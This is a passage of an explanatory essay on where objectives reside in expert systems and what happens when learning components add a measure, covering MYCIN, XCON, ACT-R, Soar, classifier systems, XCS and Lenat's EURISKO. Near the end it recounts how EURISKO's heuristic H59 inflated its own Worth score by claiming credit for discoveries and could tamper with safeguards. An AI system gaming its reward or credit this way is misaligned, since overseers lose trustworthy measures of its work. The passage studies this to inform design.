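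However, if two actions both lead to the goal, the principle selects both, so it can't predict which one the system will take. A rule engine needs its conflict-resolution strategy in this situation, and a goal such as "keep the plants alive" can't explain why LEX picked the heater on Monday and the watering on Tuesday. Newell calls the knowledge level radically incomplete and illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful rival whom he would have to marry. Even a complete account of what the princess knows and wants may not determine which door she chose.

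An observer could fill the gap by ascribing a preference for every possible combination of circumstances. Newell rejects this because such preferences only list the choices and don't use knowledge of the world to connect actions to goals. The powers of 2 that reproduced LEX's choices have the same defect.

Newell also expects that if rearranging a program's processing makes it select an action that it could not select before, the programmer has brought in new knowledge, though it could be an accident. For example, when the greenhouse owner moves the frost rule to the top of the list, the valve stays locked on frosty nights. On Newell's view, the owner probably knew something about frost and wet beds, and the program can now act on it.

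The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a similar idea, the intentional stance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, summarise it as the view that we may ascribe goals to a system when this is useful for predicting its behaviour. Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems. But he read Dennett's stance as belonging entirely to the observer, whereas he held that the knowledge level is as real as the level of circuits. So for Newell, whether a particular program has a knowledge level is an open question. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, defined a system as predictable at the knowledge level if the principle of rationality can be used to predict its behaviour.

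An observer can also explain the same behavior by different combinations of knowledge and goals. To explain MYCIN's fixed .8 against tetracycline, an observer might say that the program wanted a dying child to live but did not know that a grave infection changes the balance, or that it knew this and cared more about protecting the child's teeth. Many rewards can fit a single policy even when the observer knows what the agent believes, and here the beliefs are uncertain too.

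### How MYCIN's and XCON's makers judged and repaired them

To evaluate MYCIN, its makers had to decide what counted as good advice. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) collected prescriptions from MYCIN and nine human prescribers for ten cases of meningitis. Eight meningitis specialists then rated the prescriptions without knowing which came from the program. According to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited reprint of the article, an earlier study of blood infections had been hard to interpret because its evaluators were not blinded and disagreed about the best treatment for each case.

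The specialists rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, which would be 52 of 80 judgements if each specialist rated every case. This was higher than the scores of all five members of Stanford's medical faculty who took part, which ranged from 42.5 to 62.5 per cent.

The ratings measured whether specialists approved of a prescription, which is a proxy for whether it would help the patient. The specialists disagreed so much that they can't all have been applying the same standard in the same way. Anyone who locates MYCIN's objective in its makers' judgement therefore has to say whose judgement counts.

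Repairs give a more continuous record of what makers want. The MYCIN team planned to measure how complete its rules were by counting the counterexamples that forced a change. There is much more evidence of this kind for XCON, originally called R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its computers. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the program took a customer's order for a VAX-11 computer, worked out what was missing or needed replacing, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. DEC's manufacturing organisation had used it regularly since January 1980.

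XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it. DEC found that it could not just run the program as the university had designed it, and trained staff had to correct and extend the rules. Seven years later, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987), there were 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. If the changes fell at random, fewer than one rule in a hundred would go seven years without a change (½⁷ ≈ .008), although some parts probably changed far more often than others.

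DEC still wanted complete orders that its factories could build, and this purpose explains the direction of the changes. Someone who knew that purpose, and which components DEC was about to sell, could have guessed much about the rules of 1987, even though the rules of 1980 alone were not enough to predict them. Dietterich defines learning at the knowledge level as a change over time in a system's knowledge-level description. By that definition, XCON learned a great deal if its maintainers count as part of the system. If they don't, it learned nothing between their edits.

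The makers' purpose is less useful for predicting what XCON would do with the next order. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. If accuracy here means the share of orders configured correctly, XCON got between 1,600 and 4,000 orders wrong. Someone who expected XCON to do what DEC intended would have mispredicted those orders, but could have predicted them correctly from its rules.

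The makers' influence also depends on how easily they can change the program. Soloway and his co-authors found that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing XCON's successor in a new rule language, RIME. When changes are slow, a program can keep following a rule for months after its makers have decided that the rule is wrong.

### Parts of a program that could hold an objective

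If the objective is in the program, a programmer should be able to change it there. A useful test is whether one edit can redirect the program wherever a certain outcome is at stake, without altering the facts the program relies on. A change in behaviour isn't enough, because editing almost any rule produces one.

Pathfinder's utilities meet this requirement. If a patient comes to dread a missed cancer twice as much, the developer can change the utility of that mistake and leave all 14,000 probabilities alone. The diagnosis with the highest expected utility may then change in any case where that cancer is possible.

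Only some of the priorities behind MYCIN's advice could be changed by editing one part of the program. Lowering gentamicin's efficacy rank would make the program consider another drug first whenever the two were otherwise tied. But each rank combined several concerns about one drug, so no single rank could be edited to make MYCIN more careful about allergies in general. The aim of protecting children's teeth was no easier to isolate. The project's medical experts advised against tetracycline for children, pregnant women and breast-feeding women. A doctor might have a child's teeth in mind in all three cases, but removing the rule about children would not change the advice for the other two groups.

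The 30 per cent in the greenhouse controller's first rule is a harder case. It looks like a target, because changing it to 40 keeps the bed wetter in all weathers. But if a plumber reversed the pipes so that opening the valve drained the bed, the controller, with its code unchanged, would still open the valve whenever the soil was dry and make it drier. To find out whether a system pursues an outcome, an experimenter has to change something outside the system as well as the numbers in its code.

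### Changing what an outcome is worth

Psychologists who study animal learning use the devaluation test. They train a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food less attractive, for instance by following it with a drug that makes the rat ill. They then give the rat the lever again but deliver no food, because a rat that received the food could learn during the test that pressing brings something unpleasant.

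If the rat now presses less than rats whose food kept its value, its pressing depended on what the food was worth to it. If it presses just as much, psychologists call the behaviour a habit. Rats with moderate training usually press less, while rats with very long training often keep pressing.

The greenhouse controller fails the equivalent test. After the last tomatoes have been picked, the owner has no use for moist soil, but the controller still opens the valve whenever the probe reads below 30. Pathfinder passes as soon as somebody enters new utilities, and its probabilities can stay the same.

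A rat, though, learns that the food has lost its value by eating it and feeling ill, whereas MYCIN could not be told that a particular family did not mind stained teeth. A program may therefore fail the test either because it contains no value for the outcome or because the experimenter has not found how to change that value. It would be hard to tell which explanation was right for a rat, but a programmer can find out by reading the code.

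### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the effect of the action instead. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability .75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability .9 and on the left with probability .1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability .75 × .9 + .25 × .1 = .70. The same calculation gives the other figures.

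| Conditions | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| As described | .70 | .30 |
| Cheese usually on the left | .30 | .70 |
| Ice usually reverses the move | .30 | .70 |
| Both changes together | .70 | .30 |

A mouse that is trying to get the cheese should switch to going left after either change alone, but keep going right after both. To do this, it must be able to find out about the change, for example through repeated trials on the new ice. A mouse that always runs right does equally well in the first row but fails in the middle two. Kenton and colleagues compare such accidental success to a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

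In a further test, the experimenter separates the mouse's ends from its means by delivering the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition of an agent to a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This supports including the maintainers when asking what XCON pursued.

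Suppose *Pseudomonas* at Stanford became resistant to gentamicin, and the laboratory's sensitivity figure fell from .96 to .60. MYCIN's original therapy code would then try colistin or polymyxin first, with no change to its rules or to the code that compared the drugs. MYCIN would depend on the laboratory for the new figure, but a mouse also needs information about the ice. MYCIN had no comparable figure for how badly a drug stains teeth, so new information about staining could not alter its advice. In this narrow sense, the program by itself pursued killing bacteria but not keeping teeth white.

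The observer's choices still matter in this approach. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables are in the model. If the model omits the true goal, the variables that lead directly to it appear as goals instead. If a model of the greenhouse owner left out the tomatoes, she would seem to want moist soil for its own sake.

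### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Other researchers have tried to quantify the observer's judgment. *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau and colleagues (2018), compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent, which mostly acts to achieve some goal and occasionally acts at random, with the hypothesis that it is just a device. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the method gives simpler goals a higher prior probability and then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. Kenton and colleagues object that a system with only a few possible behaviours is already so easy to describe that adding a goal can't shorten the description. They also object that the method considers only what the system actually does, so it might mistake the lucky rock for an agent.

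MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It shows how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n possible actions, it is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a|s) − ln(1/n)]

Here π_β(a|s) is the probability that a softmax policy pursuing the goal would take action a in situation s, and β sets how reliably that policy picks the better action. Because β is chosen to fit the system's behaviour best, an incompetent system can still score above zero. A mouse that heads for visible cheese 80 per cent of the time has an average log probability of .8 × ln .8 + .2 × ln .2 ≈ −.50. Random guessing between two directions gives ln .5 ≈ −.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, .19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese has an MEG of .69.

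The same calculation applies to the greenhouse controller. Suppose the four combinations of dry or moist soil and frost or no frost are equally common. The controller either opens the valve or leaves it shut. Opening it always makes a dry bed moist, and a moist bed stays moist either way. The observer first assumes the goal is a moist bed.

- With the rules in the order 1, 2, 3, the valve always opens when the soil is dry. The goal predicts this perfectly, which gains .69. When the soil is moist, the goal gives no reason to prefer either action and gains nothing. The average is about .35.
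- With the order 3, 1, 2, the valve stays shut on dry nights with frost and opens on dry nights without it. A goal that concerns only moisture can't distinguish these nights, so it predicts no better than a coin toss, and MEG is 0.

Moving one rule therefore removes all the measured goal-directedness towards moist soil. But if the observer lets the goal depend on the forecast, as in "a moist bed, except on frosty nights", the second program also scores .35. The score depends on which variables the observer thought to include. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than proof that there is none. An observer can also give every deterministic program the maximum score by counting its actions as outcomes.

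MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge and a gusty wind. When they made a good policy act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. The score of an optimal policy also fell when they enlarged the target area from one square to four, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

Two features of MEG limit what it can show about expert systems. A program that always chose the worst action for a goal would score as highly as one that always chose the best, although MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign in such cases. MEG also covers only the situations a system normally meets. A goal such as "make the patient well" could score highly over a thousand routine infections even if it failed for the dying six-year-old, because that one case would hardly affect the average.

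### Doxycycline and a rule that outlives its reason

A later change in medical knowledge is a hard example. Doctors long avoided giving young children any drug in the tetracycline family, including doxycycline. Later research found that short courses of doxycycline do not visibly stain young children's teeth. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends the drug for children of any age with suspected Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease that can kill within days.

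Suppose a hospital program has a rule, broader than MYCIN's, against giving any drug in the tetracycline family to a child under 8. Doctors then change their beliefs about whether these drugs stain teeth. Kenton and colleagues' definition concerns this kind of change, in the believed effect of an action. It is not devaluation, because white teeth are still valued. How the program responds depends on how its developers built it and on who still maintains it.

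| System | What would stop the warning against short courses of doxycycline |
|---|---|
| The rules alone | Nothing |
| The rules and their maintainers | Someone hears of the evidence, remembers that teeth were the reason, and edits the rule |
| A program written by XPLAIN's method | Someone corrects the fact about doxycycline and runs the automatic programmer again |
| A program with stated probabilities and utilities, like Pathfinder | Someone lowers the probability of staining |

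In every row but the first, a person has to supply the new evidence, but how much else that person must know varies. The maintainer of a plain rule base has to recover a reason that the rule leaves out, while the other two designs keep staining separate from the advice.

An observer who had ascribed the goal "avoid stained teeth" to the rules alone would now make wrong predictions. "Keep this family of drugs away from young children" would work better. Before the discovery, either description would have given the same predictions. The rules' effective goal has always concerned the drugs, and the new evidence only revealed the difference between the two descriptions.

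Kenton and colleagues' way of separating ends from means could reveal whether the maintainers care only about lawsuits. A new law might, for example, protect doctors from being sued over stained teeth. If the maintainers then lost interest in whether doxycycline stains, their aim had been to avoid lawsuits. If they still followed the research and revised the rule when the evidence changed, they cared about teeth, or about something that depends on them, such as the child's happiness.

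Whether to include the maintainers depends on what one wants to predict. They are the best guide to whether the rule will still exist in five years. But if a child arrives tonight with spotted fever, the program will warn against doxycycline whatever its maintainers want, unless they have already edited the rule. If the hospital keeps using the program after the maintainers leave, only the first row of the table applies.

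## How a learning component brings a measure into a rule system

Without maintainers, a rule base keeps giving the same advice. One way to keep it changing is to add a learning component, which alters the rules, their strengths or the choice among them. XCON's maintainers could look at a bad configuration, decide what was wrong and rewrite a rule without stating how good each configuration was. A learning component that takes over part of their job lacks that judgement. It has to compare the results of different behaviours, and someone has to specify in advance how to compare them.

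A ranking of results would be enough if each behaviour always led to the same result. When results vary by chance, a ranking may not show which behaviour is better, as with the hospital reminders that had different chances of being appropriate. The component then needs numbers that represent how far apart the results are.

The greenhouse owner could compare whole weeks and say which she prefers instead of stating the numbers, but a component that learned from those answers would still have to count them or fit a score to them. A program can also acquire rules without scoring anything. Soar, a rule-based system that Newell helped to create, can summarise the steps that solved a problem as a new rule, so it doesn't have to repeat them. This process, called *chunking*, saves time but does not assess whether the solution was good.

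### Expected gain and utility in ACT-R

ACT-R is a theory of human thinking in the form of a rule-based program, developed by the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. It learns about rules in two ways. One, *production compilation*, forms complex rules out of simpler ones. The other, utility learning, leaves the rules as they are and changes the order in which the engine prefers them, and this is where a measure comes in. According to Rudin and Duek (2015), in *Subsymbolic Performance of ACT-R*, the engine ranks the members of the conflict set by their expected gain:

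E = P × G − C

Here P is the probability of achieving the current goal if the rule fires, C is the expected time to achieve it, and G is the value of the goal, measured as the maximum time the system will spend on it.

Suppose a model of a person is copying a pattern of coloured blocks. One rule recalls the next colour from memory, and another looks at the pattern again. The engine records how often each rule works and how long it takes. Recalling has worked 14 times out of 20 and has taken 20 seconds in all, so P is .7 and C is 1 second. Looking has worked 19 times out of 20 and has taken 60 seconds in all, so P is .95 and C is 3 seconds.

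| Value of the goal, G | Recalling | Looking | Rule the engine prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | .7 × 20 − 1 = 13 | .95 × 20 − 3 = 16 | Looking |
| 5 seconds | .7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5 | .95 × 5 − 3 = 1.75 | Recalling |

The preference changes when G is 8 seconds. P and C come from experience, but the modeller has to choose G because it can't be learned that way. The modeller also decides which events count as successes.

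ACT-R's newer method drops the separate records and keeps one number for each rule, its utility U. After the rule's nth use, the engine applies

U(n) = U(n−1) + α[R(n) − U(n−1)]

where R(n) is the reward that followed, minus the time between the rule's firing and the reward. The learning rate α sets how far U moves towards the latest result. If α is .2, U starts at 0, and the rule is followed by two good results and one bad one, the steps are:

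- First use, R = 10: 0 + .2 × (10 − 0) = 2
- Second use, R = 10: 2 + .2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6
- Third use, R = 0: 3.6 + .2 × (0 − 3.6) = 2.88

This formula gives old results less weight than a plain average does. If a rule earns 10 on each of a hundred uses and then 5 on each of the next ten, its plain average is still 9.5, while its utility has fallen to about 5.5. Subtracting time from reward also makes one unit of reward worth one second. For example, a correct block that brings a reward of 13 and takes 3 seconds gives an R of 10. The size of the reward, which the modeller chooses, therefore sets how much time success is worth, as G did before.

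These choices are easy to see in the software because the modeller has to make them. A user page for Python ACT-R, signed by terry (2009), lists six learning rules. They include the old expected gain rule, with G set to 20 in the sample line; two variants that weight it differently; and the new standard rule, with α set to .2. Yang and Stocco add another number, M, to the goal itself to represent how motivated the person is.

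Unusually, ACT-R researchers choose a measure to make the model behave like people. *Learning to Choose the Most Effective Strategy*, by Gray, Schoelles and Sims, studied people who traded relying on memory against looking again in a block-copying task. ACT-R's default method failed to reproduce how people learned to make that trade-off, so the researchers ran their model with four other ways of tallying success and failure. They deliberately gave the model an objective different from their own purpose. Its engine raised a score for copying blocks quickly, but a model that copied blocks better than people do would have been a failure.

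ACT-R adds random noise to the utility scores, so the engine does not always fire the matching rule with the highest utility. A learning component needs some variation like this because a rule that never fires produces no new evidence. MYCIN did not learn from its cases, so trying its second-ranked drug would not have improved its later recommendations.

### What Soar leaves for its numbers to decide

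In Soar, rules propose *operators*, which are possible actions, and other rules create preferences among them. Many preferences contain no numbers. A rule can mark one operator as better than another, as best or worst, or as required or prohibited. An example in Penn State's *What PREFERENCES are* makes eating better than drinking if the desired state is one without hunger. That condition refers to a wanted result, unlike the time tags in LEX.

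Soar uses numbers only if these symbolic preferences fail to single out an operator. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, explains that special rules hold a number, called a Q-value, for each combination of state and operator. The Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow from choosing that operator in that state, with later rewards usually counting for less. When a reward arrives, Soar moves the Q-value part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next choice, much as ACT-R moves U towards R. Learning is off by default, so the developer has to switch it on. In a Soar tutorial, an agent can go left or right, and both Q-values start at 0.

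A Soar version of the greenhouse program could have a rule that makes shutting off the gas the best job whenever the alarm is on. Even if lighting the heater had a learned value of 50, the program would still shut off the gas, because it would never use that value. On an evening without an alarm or a frost forecast, the program would use the learned values to choose. Suppose watering the bed has a value of .2 and watering the roots by hand has .5. One of Soar's methods, a softmax policy, divides the difference between the values by a "temperature" that the developer sets. The odds in favour of watering by hand are e³, or about 20 to 1, at a temperature of .1, but only about 1.35 to 1 at a temperature of 1.

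This arrangement lets a developer keep some decisions out of the learner's reach, which is probably its main appeal for anyone adding learning to an expert system. But it protects only the decisions that the symbolic rules cover. Suppose the developer prohibits lighting the heater for an hour after a gas alarm. Later, someone adds a job that lights a gas burner to raise the carbon dioxide level, which makes plants grow faster, and forgets to extend the prohibition to it. A reward for growth could then lead the program to light the burner within an hour of a gas alarm.

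The rewards come from the developer too. Soar reads them from working memory, where ordinary rules can put them, so the learning component's objective may itself be an if-then rule in the rule base. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), by John Laird, describes most of Soar's knowledge as symbol structures, with numbers that bias which of them the system retrieves and learns. This description fits a mixed design. Deleting all the numbers would leave a working set of rules, but the system often could not select its next action.

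### Bids and the bucket brigade

The learned numbers in ACT-R and Soar help choose among rules or operators. From the 1970s onwards, John Holland of the University of Michigan designed *classifier systems* so that the numbers could also determine which rules exist. A classifier is a simple if-then rule, usually a short string in which some positions can match anything. Each classifier has a strength. When several classifiers match the situation, each makes a bid, typically a fixed fraction of its strength multiplied by its specificity. Those with the highest bids are most likely to act.

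The bids are also payments. A classifier that wins pays its bid to the one whose action satisfied its condition, and the environment pays the classifier that acts at the end. Holland called this the *bucket brigade*, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. Suppose three greenhouse rules always fire in sequence. Rule 1 concludes that the bed is dry, Rule 2 concludes that it needs water, and Rule 3 opens the valve, for which the environment pays 100. Each rule starts with a strength of 0 and bids a tenth of its strength, and no other rules compete with them.

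| After run | Strength of Rule 1 | Strength of Rule 2 | Strength of Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 190 |
| 3 | 1 | 28 | 271 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 52.3 | 343.9 |

In the third run, for example, Rule 2 pays out 1, a tenth of its 10, and receives 19, a tenth of Rule 3's 190, so it ends with 28. All three strengths eventually approach 1,000, the level at which a rule pays out and receives 100 in each run. Rule 1 never receives anything from the environment, but it becomes as strong as Rule 3 because the environment's payment depends on it. The method therefore credits an early step for a later success using only transactions between neighbouring rules. It is slow, however, because each run carries the payment back by just one rule.

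A genetic algorithm then copies the stronger classifiers, recombines parts of them and removes weaker ones. *Clever Algorithms*, a programming handbook, describes the objective of the whole system as optimising payoff. Whoever sets up the environment decides what earns payoff, and this is the only part of the design that learning cannot change. Learning can revise the rules, their strengths and the order in which they fire.

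### A general rule that wins where it is wrong

Strength has to do several jobs in Holland's design. It forecasts what a rule will earn, decides which rule acts, and determines which rules the genetic algorithm will copy. A constructed example shows how these jobs can conflict. The valve starts every hour shut, dry and moist hours are equally common, and the owner has chosen these payments:

| Situation | Opening the valve | Leaving it shut |
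|---|---|---|
| A: dry soil | 1,000 | 0 |
| B: moist soil | 0 | 10 |

She pays 1,000 for rescuing a dry bed because the crop depends on it, and 10 for leaving a moist bed alone because that only saves a little water. Two of the rules are:

- General rule: if the valve is shut, open it.
- Specialist for B: if the valve is shut and the soil is moist, leave it shut.

The general rule earns 1,000 in A and 0 in B, an average of 500. The specialist always earns 10. If strength equals average earnings, the general rule beats the specialist in B by 500 to 10, opens the valve on moist soil, and earns nothing. An engine that ranked rules by specificity would have correctly chosen the specialist without any learning, because the specialist has two conditions and the general rule has one.

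The mistake is an error by the owner's own measure, since choosing the specialist in B would raise average earnings from 500 an hour to 505. The system never has to choose between the 1,000 and the 10, because they are earned in different hours. In a moist hour, the only relevant comparison is between 10 and 0. Averaging the general rule's earnings over both situations lets the payment from dry hours affect a decision to which it is irrelevant.

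Kovacs, in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, attributes the poor results of strength-based systems on some fairly simple tasks to rules of this kind, which he calls *strong overgeneral* rules. In *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, he describes them as the "Achilles' heel" of traditional classifier systems. He also distinguishes *fit overgeneral* rules, which the genetic algorithm selects for copying too often. In Holland's design, strong rules are also fit, so the general rule would both take control in the moist hours and be copied more often.

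Strong overgeneral rules depend on how the reward function treats different situations. Let a be the payment for the right action in dry soil, b the payment for the right action in moist soil, and f the share of hours that are dry. Wrong actions pay nothing. The general rule then averages f × a, and it beats the specialist in moist soil if

f × a > b

If the rewards are equal, the general rule can't beat the specialist, because f is less than 1. But if one situation is common, a fairly small difference in rewards is enough. If nine hours in ten are dry, a reward of 1,000 for dry soil lets the general rule beat a specialist that receives 800.

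*Strength or Accuracy?*, also by Kovacs, considers why designers might want to reward right actions unequally. It also shows that they cannot solve the problem by rewarding every right action equally in non-trivial tasks with several steps, because the value of a right action depends on how far away the reward is. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by .9, the right action on the last step before a reward of 1,000 is worth 1,000, but the right action nine steps earlier is worth about 387. A general rule that is right on the last step and ruins the attempt on the earlier one averages 500 if both steps are equally common. It would beat the correct rule on the earlier step, even though the designer rewards only one thing.

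Another possible solution is to base fitness on specificity as well as strength. In a small experiment, Zaghlul and Mahdi (2013) had classifier systems sort stimuli with three features into two categories. The systems did worse when fitness depended on strength alone than when it depended on both. But multiplying strength by specificity does not solve the problem in the greenhouse example, because the general rule gets 500 × 1 and the specialist gets only 10 × 2.

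### XCS and accuracy of prediction

In *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* (1995), Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, a system that changed how a rule's fitness is determined. Each rule predicts the payment it will bring, and its fitness depends on the accuracy of that prediction, not the size of the payment. A general rule that predicts 500 but receives either 1,000 or 0 is wrong by 500 every time. A specialist rule that predicts 10 and receives 10 is therefore fitter, despite the small payment.

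In a widely used version, a rule whose average error ε is below a tolerance ε₀ has an accuracy of 1. Above the tolerance, its accuracy is

κ = .1 × (ε ÷ ε₀)⁻⁵

With a tolerance of 10, the general rule's accuracy is .1 × 50⁻⁵, or about .0000000003.

Accuracy alone would not correct the decision in a moist hour. If the general rule were the only one in favour of opening the valve, its prediction of 500 would still beat the specialist's 10. XCS solves this by also keeping accurate rules about bad actions. Wilson ran the genetic algorithm separately within groups of rules that match the same situation, so the population tends to develop a complete map from situations and actions to payments. In the greenhouse, the relevant rules would be:

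| Rule | Prediction | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve in any soil | 500 | 500 | .0000000003 |
| Open the valve in dry soil | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Open the valve in moist soil | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave the valve shut in moist soil | 10 | 0 | 1 |

XCS estimates the value of opening the valve in a moist hour by averaging the predictions of the rules that recommend it, weighted by fitness. Because fitness is based on accuracy, the result is practically 0. Leaving the valve shut is worth 10, so XCS leaves it shut. The system uses predicted reward to choose actions and accuracy to choose rules. It also favours general rules as long as they are accurate, which keeps needless special cases out of the map.

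XCS has trouble when rewards vary by chance. Suppose the valve sticks, so that opening it in dry soil earns a reward of 1,000 only 80 per cent of the time. The correct rule for dry soil now predicts 800, with an average error of 320 (.8 × 200 + .2 × 800). The general rule predicts 400, with an average error of 480. The correct rule was about three billion times as accurate as the general one when the valve worked reliably, but it is now less than eight times as accurate, because the formula does not distinguish errors caused by chance from errors caused by a bad rule.

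The exponent of 5 also affects this, since an exponent of 1 would reduce the advantage to 1.5 times. Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, trace three successive versions of the accuracy function and the reasons for them, so the measure meant to fix Holland's has itself needed fixing. Bull, in *Exploiting generalisation symmetries in accuracy-based learning classifier systems*, points out that Wilson's grouping can hinder generalisations that hold in much the same way for different actions. He proposes rules that contain several actions and keep separate records for each.

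XCS learns to predict whatever reward it receives from the environment. If the owner had mistakenly set the reward for opening the valve on moist soil to 1,000, an accurate rule would predict 1,000, and the system would flood the bed.

### EURISKO and the worth of a heuristic

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO went further than classifier systems because its rules could rewrite one another and, for a time, the code that judged them. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* (1983) that he conceived the program at Stanford in 1976 to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb for making discoveries. The program stored both heuristics and concepts, such as a prime number or a ship's weapon, as records with named slots, so one heuristic could examine and alter another.

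Most records had a slot called Worth, with a value from 0 to 1,000, that helped determine what the program did next. All else being equal, the program chose more specific heuristics over more general ones, faster ones over slower ones, and those with a higher Worth over those with a lower Worth. A heuristic with a high Worth therefore had more chances to influence the rest of the program.

The values changed with experience. Lenat applied EURISKO to Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. The record for an energy gun started with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles showed that players could buy enough armour to protect their ships from such guns. A separate slot, MyWorth, held a rating of how useful the record had been to the program's research, taking into account computing time and fruitful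 analogies. This rating fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and learned little.

Winning simulated battles was a good measure for Lenat's purpose, which was to win a tournament. EURISKO's fleets won the national championship in 1981 and, under changed rules, in 1982. Many of the designs exploited oddities in the game. A hit to a ship's crew, for instance, reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough for the ship to fight as before. Lenat acknowledged that discoveries like this had little to do with real naval design but didn't consider that a flaw.

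Lenat's own judgement guided EURISKO alongside its numerical score, so his role was something like that of XCON's maintainers. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. He credited the first victory 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to the program.

Lenat reports that H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO created, quickly reached a Worth of 999 without discovering anything. He and his colleagues could not see what was so good about it. When they monitored it, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program had no separate way to check which heuristics deserved credit.

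According to Lenat, this kind of trick was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. So much of the program was open to change because its designers wanted it to improve its own methods. Lenat finally set aside a small layer of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. ACT-R and Soar limit the problem because their reward-learning methods adjust numbers attached to rules and do not change the scoring procedure.

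(Another heuristic recommended eliminating every heuristic that the machine had created. It was itself one of the first to go, and the problem ended there.)

Lenat's story of H59 is a developer's anecdote, told in one paragraph without the heuristic's code or a record of how its Worth rose. He had an obvious interest in showing that his program did surprising things, but he was well placed to know what happened, and the story doesn't make the design of his evaluation system look good.

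Some surviving records make it more plausible. *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, a journalist's account from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, reports that the slot for each record's creator at first contained Lenat's name, and that the names of heuristics gradually appeared in more of these slots. A log of a run on 29 March 1981, in the Stanford archive SAILDART (1981), shows that a heuristic called H1 contained an instruction to label the tasks it proposed with "CreditTo" and its own name. A log from nine days earlier, also in SAILDART, includes tasks that credit both H5 and H1. So heuristics wrote at least some of the credit entries, and a heuristic with a different instruction could have written a different entry.

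The later log also records small changes to the code that calculated worth. H1 set the worth of a new conjecture partly from H1's own worth. While making a variant of H1, EURISKO replaced the name "H1" in that calculation with "H1-1", the name of another variant. The program also treated Worth as a concept with a Worth of its own. It made a copy in which that value was 71 instead of 305, found the copy indistinguishable from an existing record and marked it for destruction. Both changes show that ordinary mutations could alter the names and numbers that a heuristic like H59 would have had to exploit, though neither involved a heuristic stealing credit.

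EURISKO's source code, which many people had thought lost, has been found. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding it in SAILDART in late 2023, after Lenat's death led to his files no longer being password-protected. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 provides a version that runs on a revived form of the original programming language. Neither source mentions H59.

A programmer could test part of the story by checking in the code how heuristics received credit and whether they could alter that procedure. The code is less likely to settle whether H59 existed. EURISKO created H59 during a run, so it may not appear in the files Lenat used to start the program, and he did much of the later work on Xerox machines whose saved memory has probably not survived. A new run that produced a similar heuristic would show that Lenat's account was possible, but not that H59 existed.

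## The argument that an added measure changes the system's goal

EURISKO's H59 and the greenhouse's overgeneral rule both scored well without doing what anyone wanted, but in each case the program had a fault in the way it gave out credit. A learning component can also work exactly as its developers intended and still leave a rule system pursuing something new. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

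1. The measure omits something that the rules protected.
2. The learning component has room to act on the omission.
3. Training moves the system's behaviour towards whatever raises the measure.
4. A system's effective goal is whatever training selects for.

If all four are true, the system's goal changes although nobody decided to change it.

Take a hospital program that checks prescriptions and can display one warning at a time. Its old rules displayed the gravest warning that applied. The hospital then adds a learning component that ranks warnings by how often doctors accept them, which means changing the prescription. Two warnings apply to a certain prescription, with these invented figures:

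| Warning | How often doctors accept it | Harm prevented when they do | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Trivial | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |

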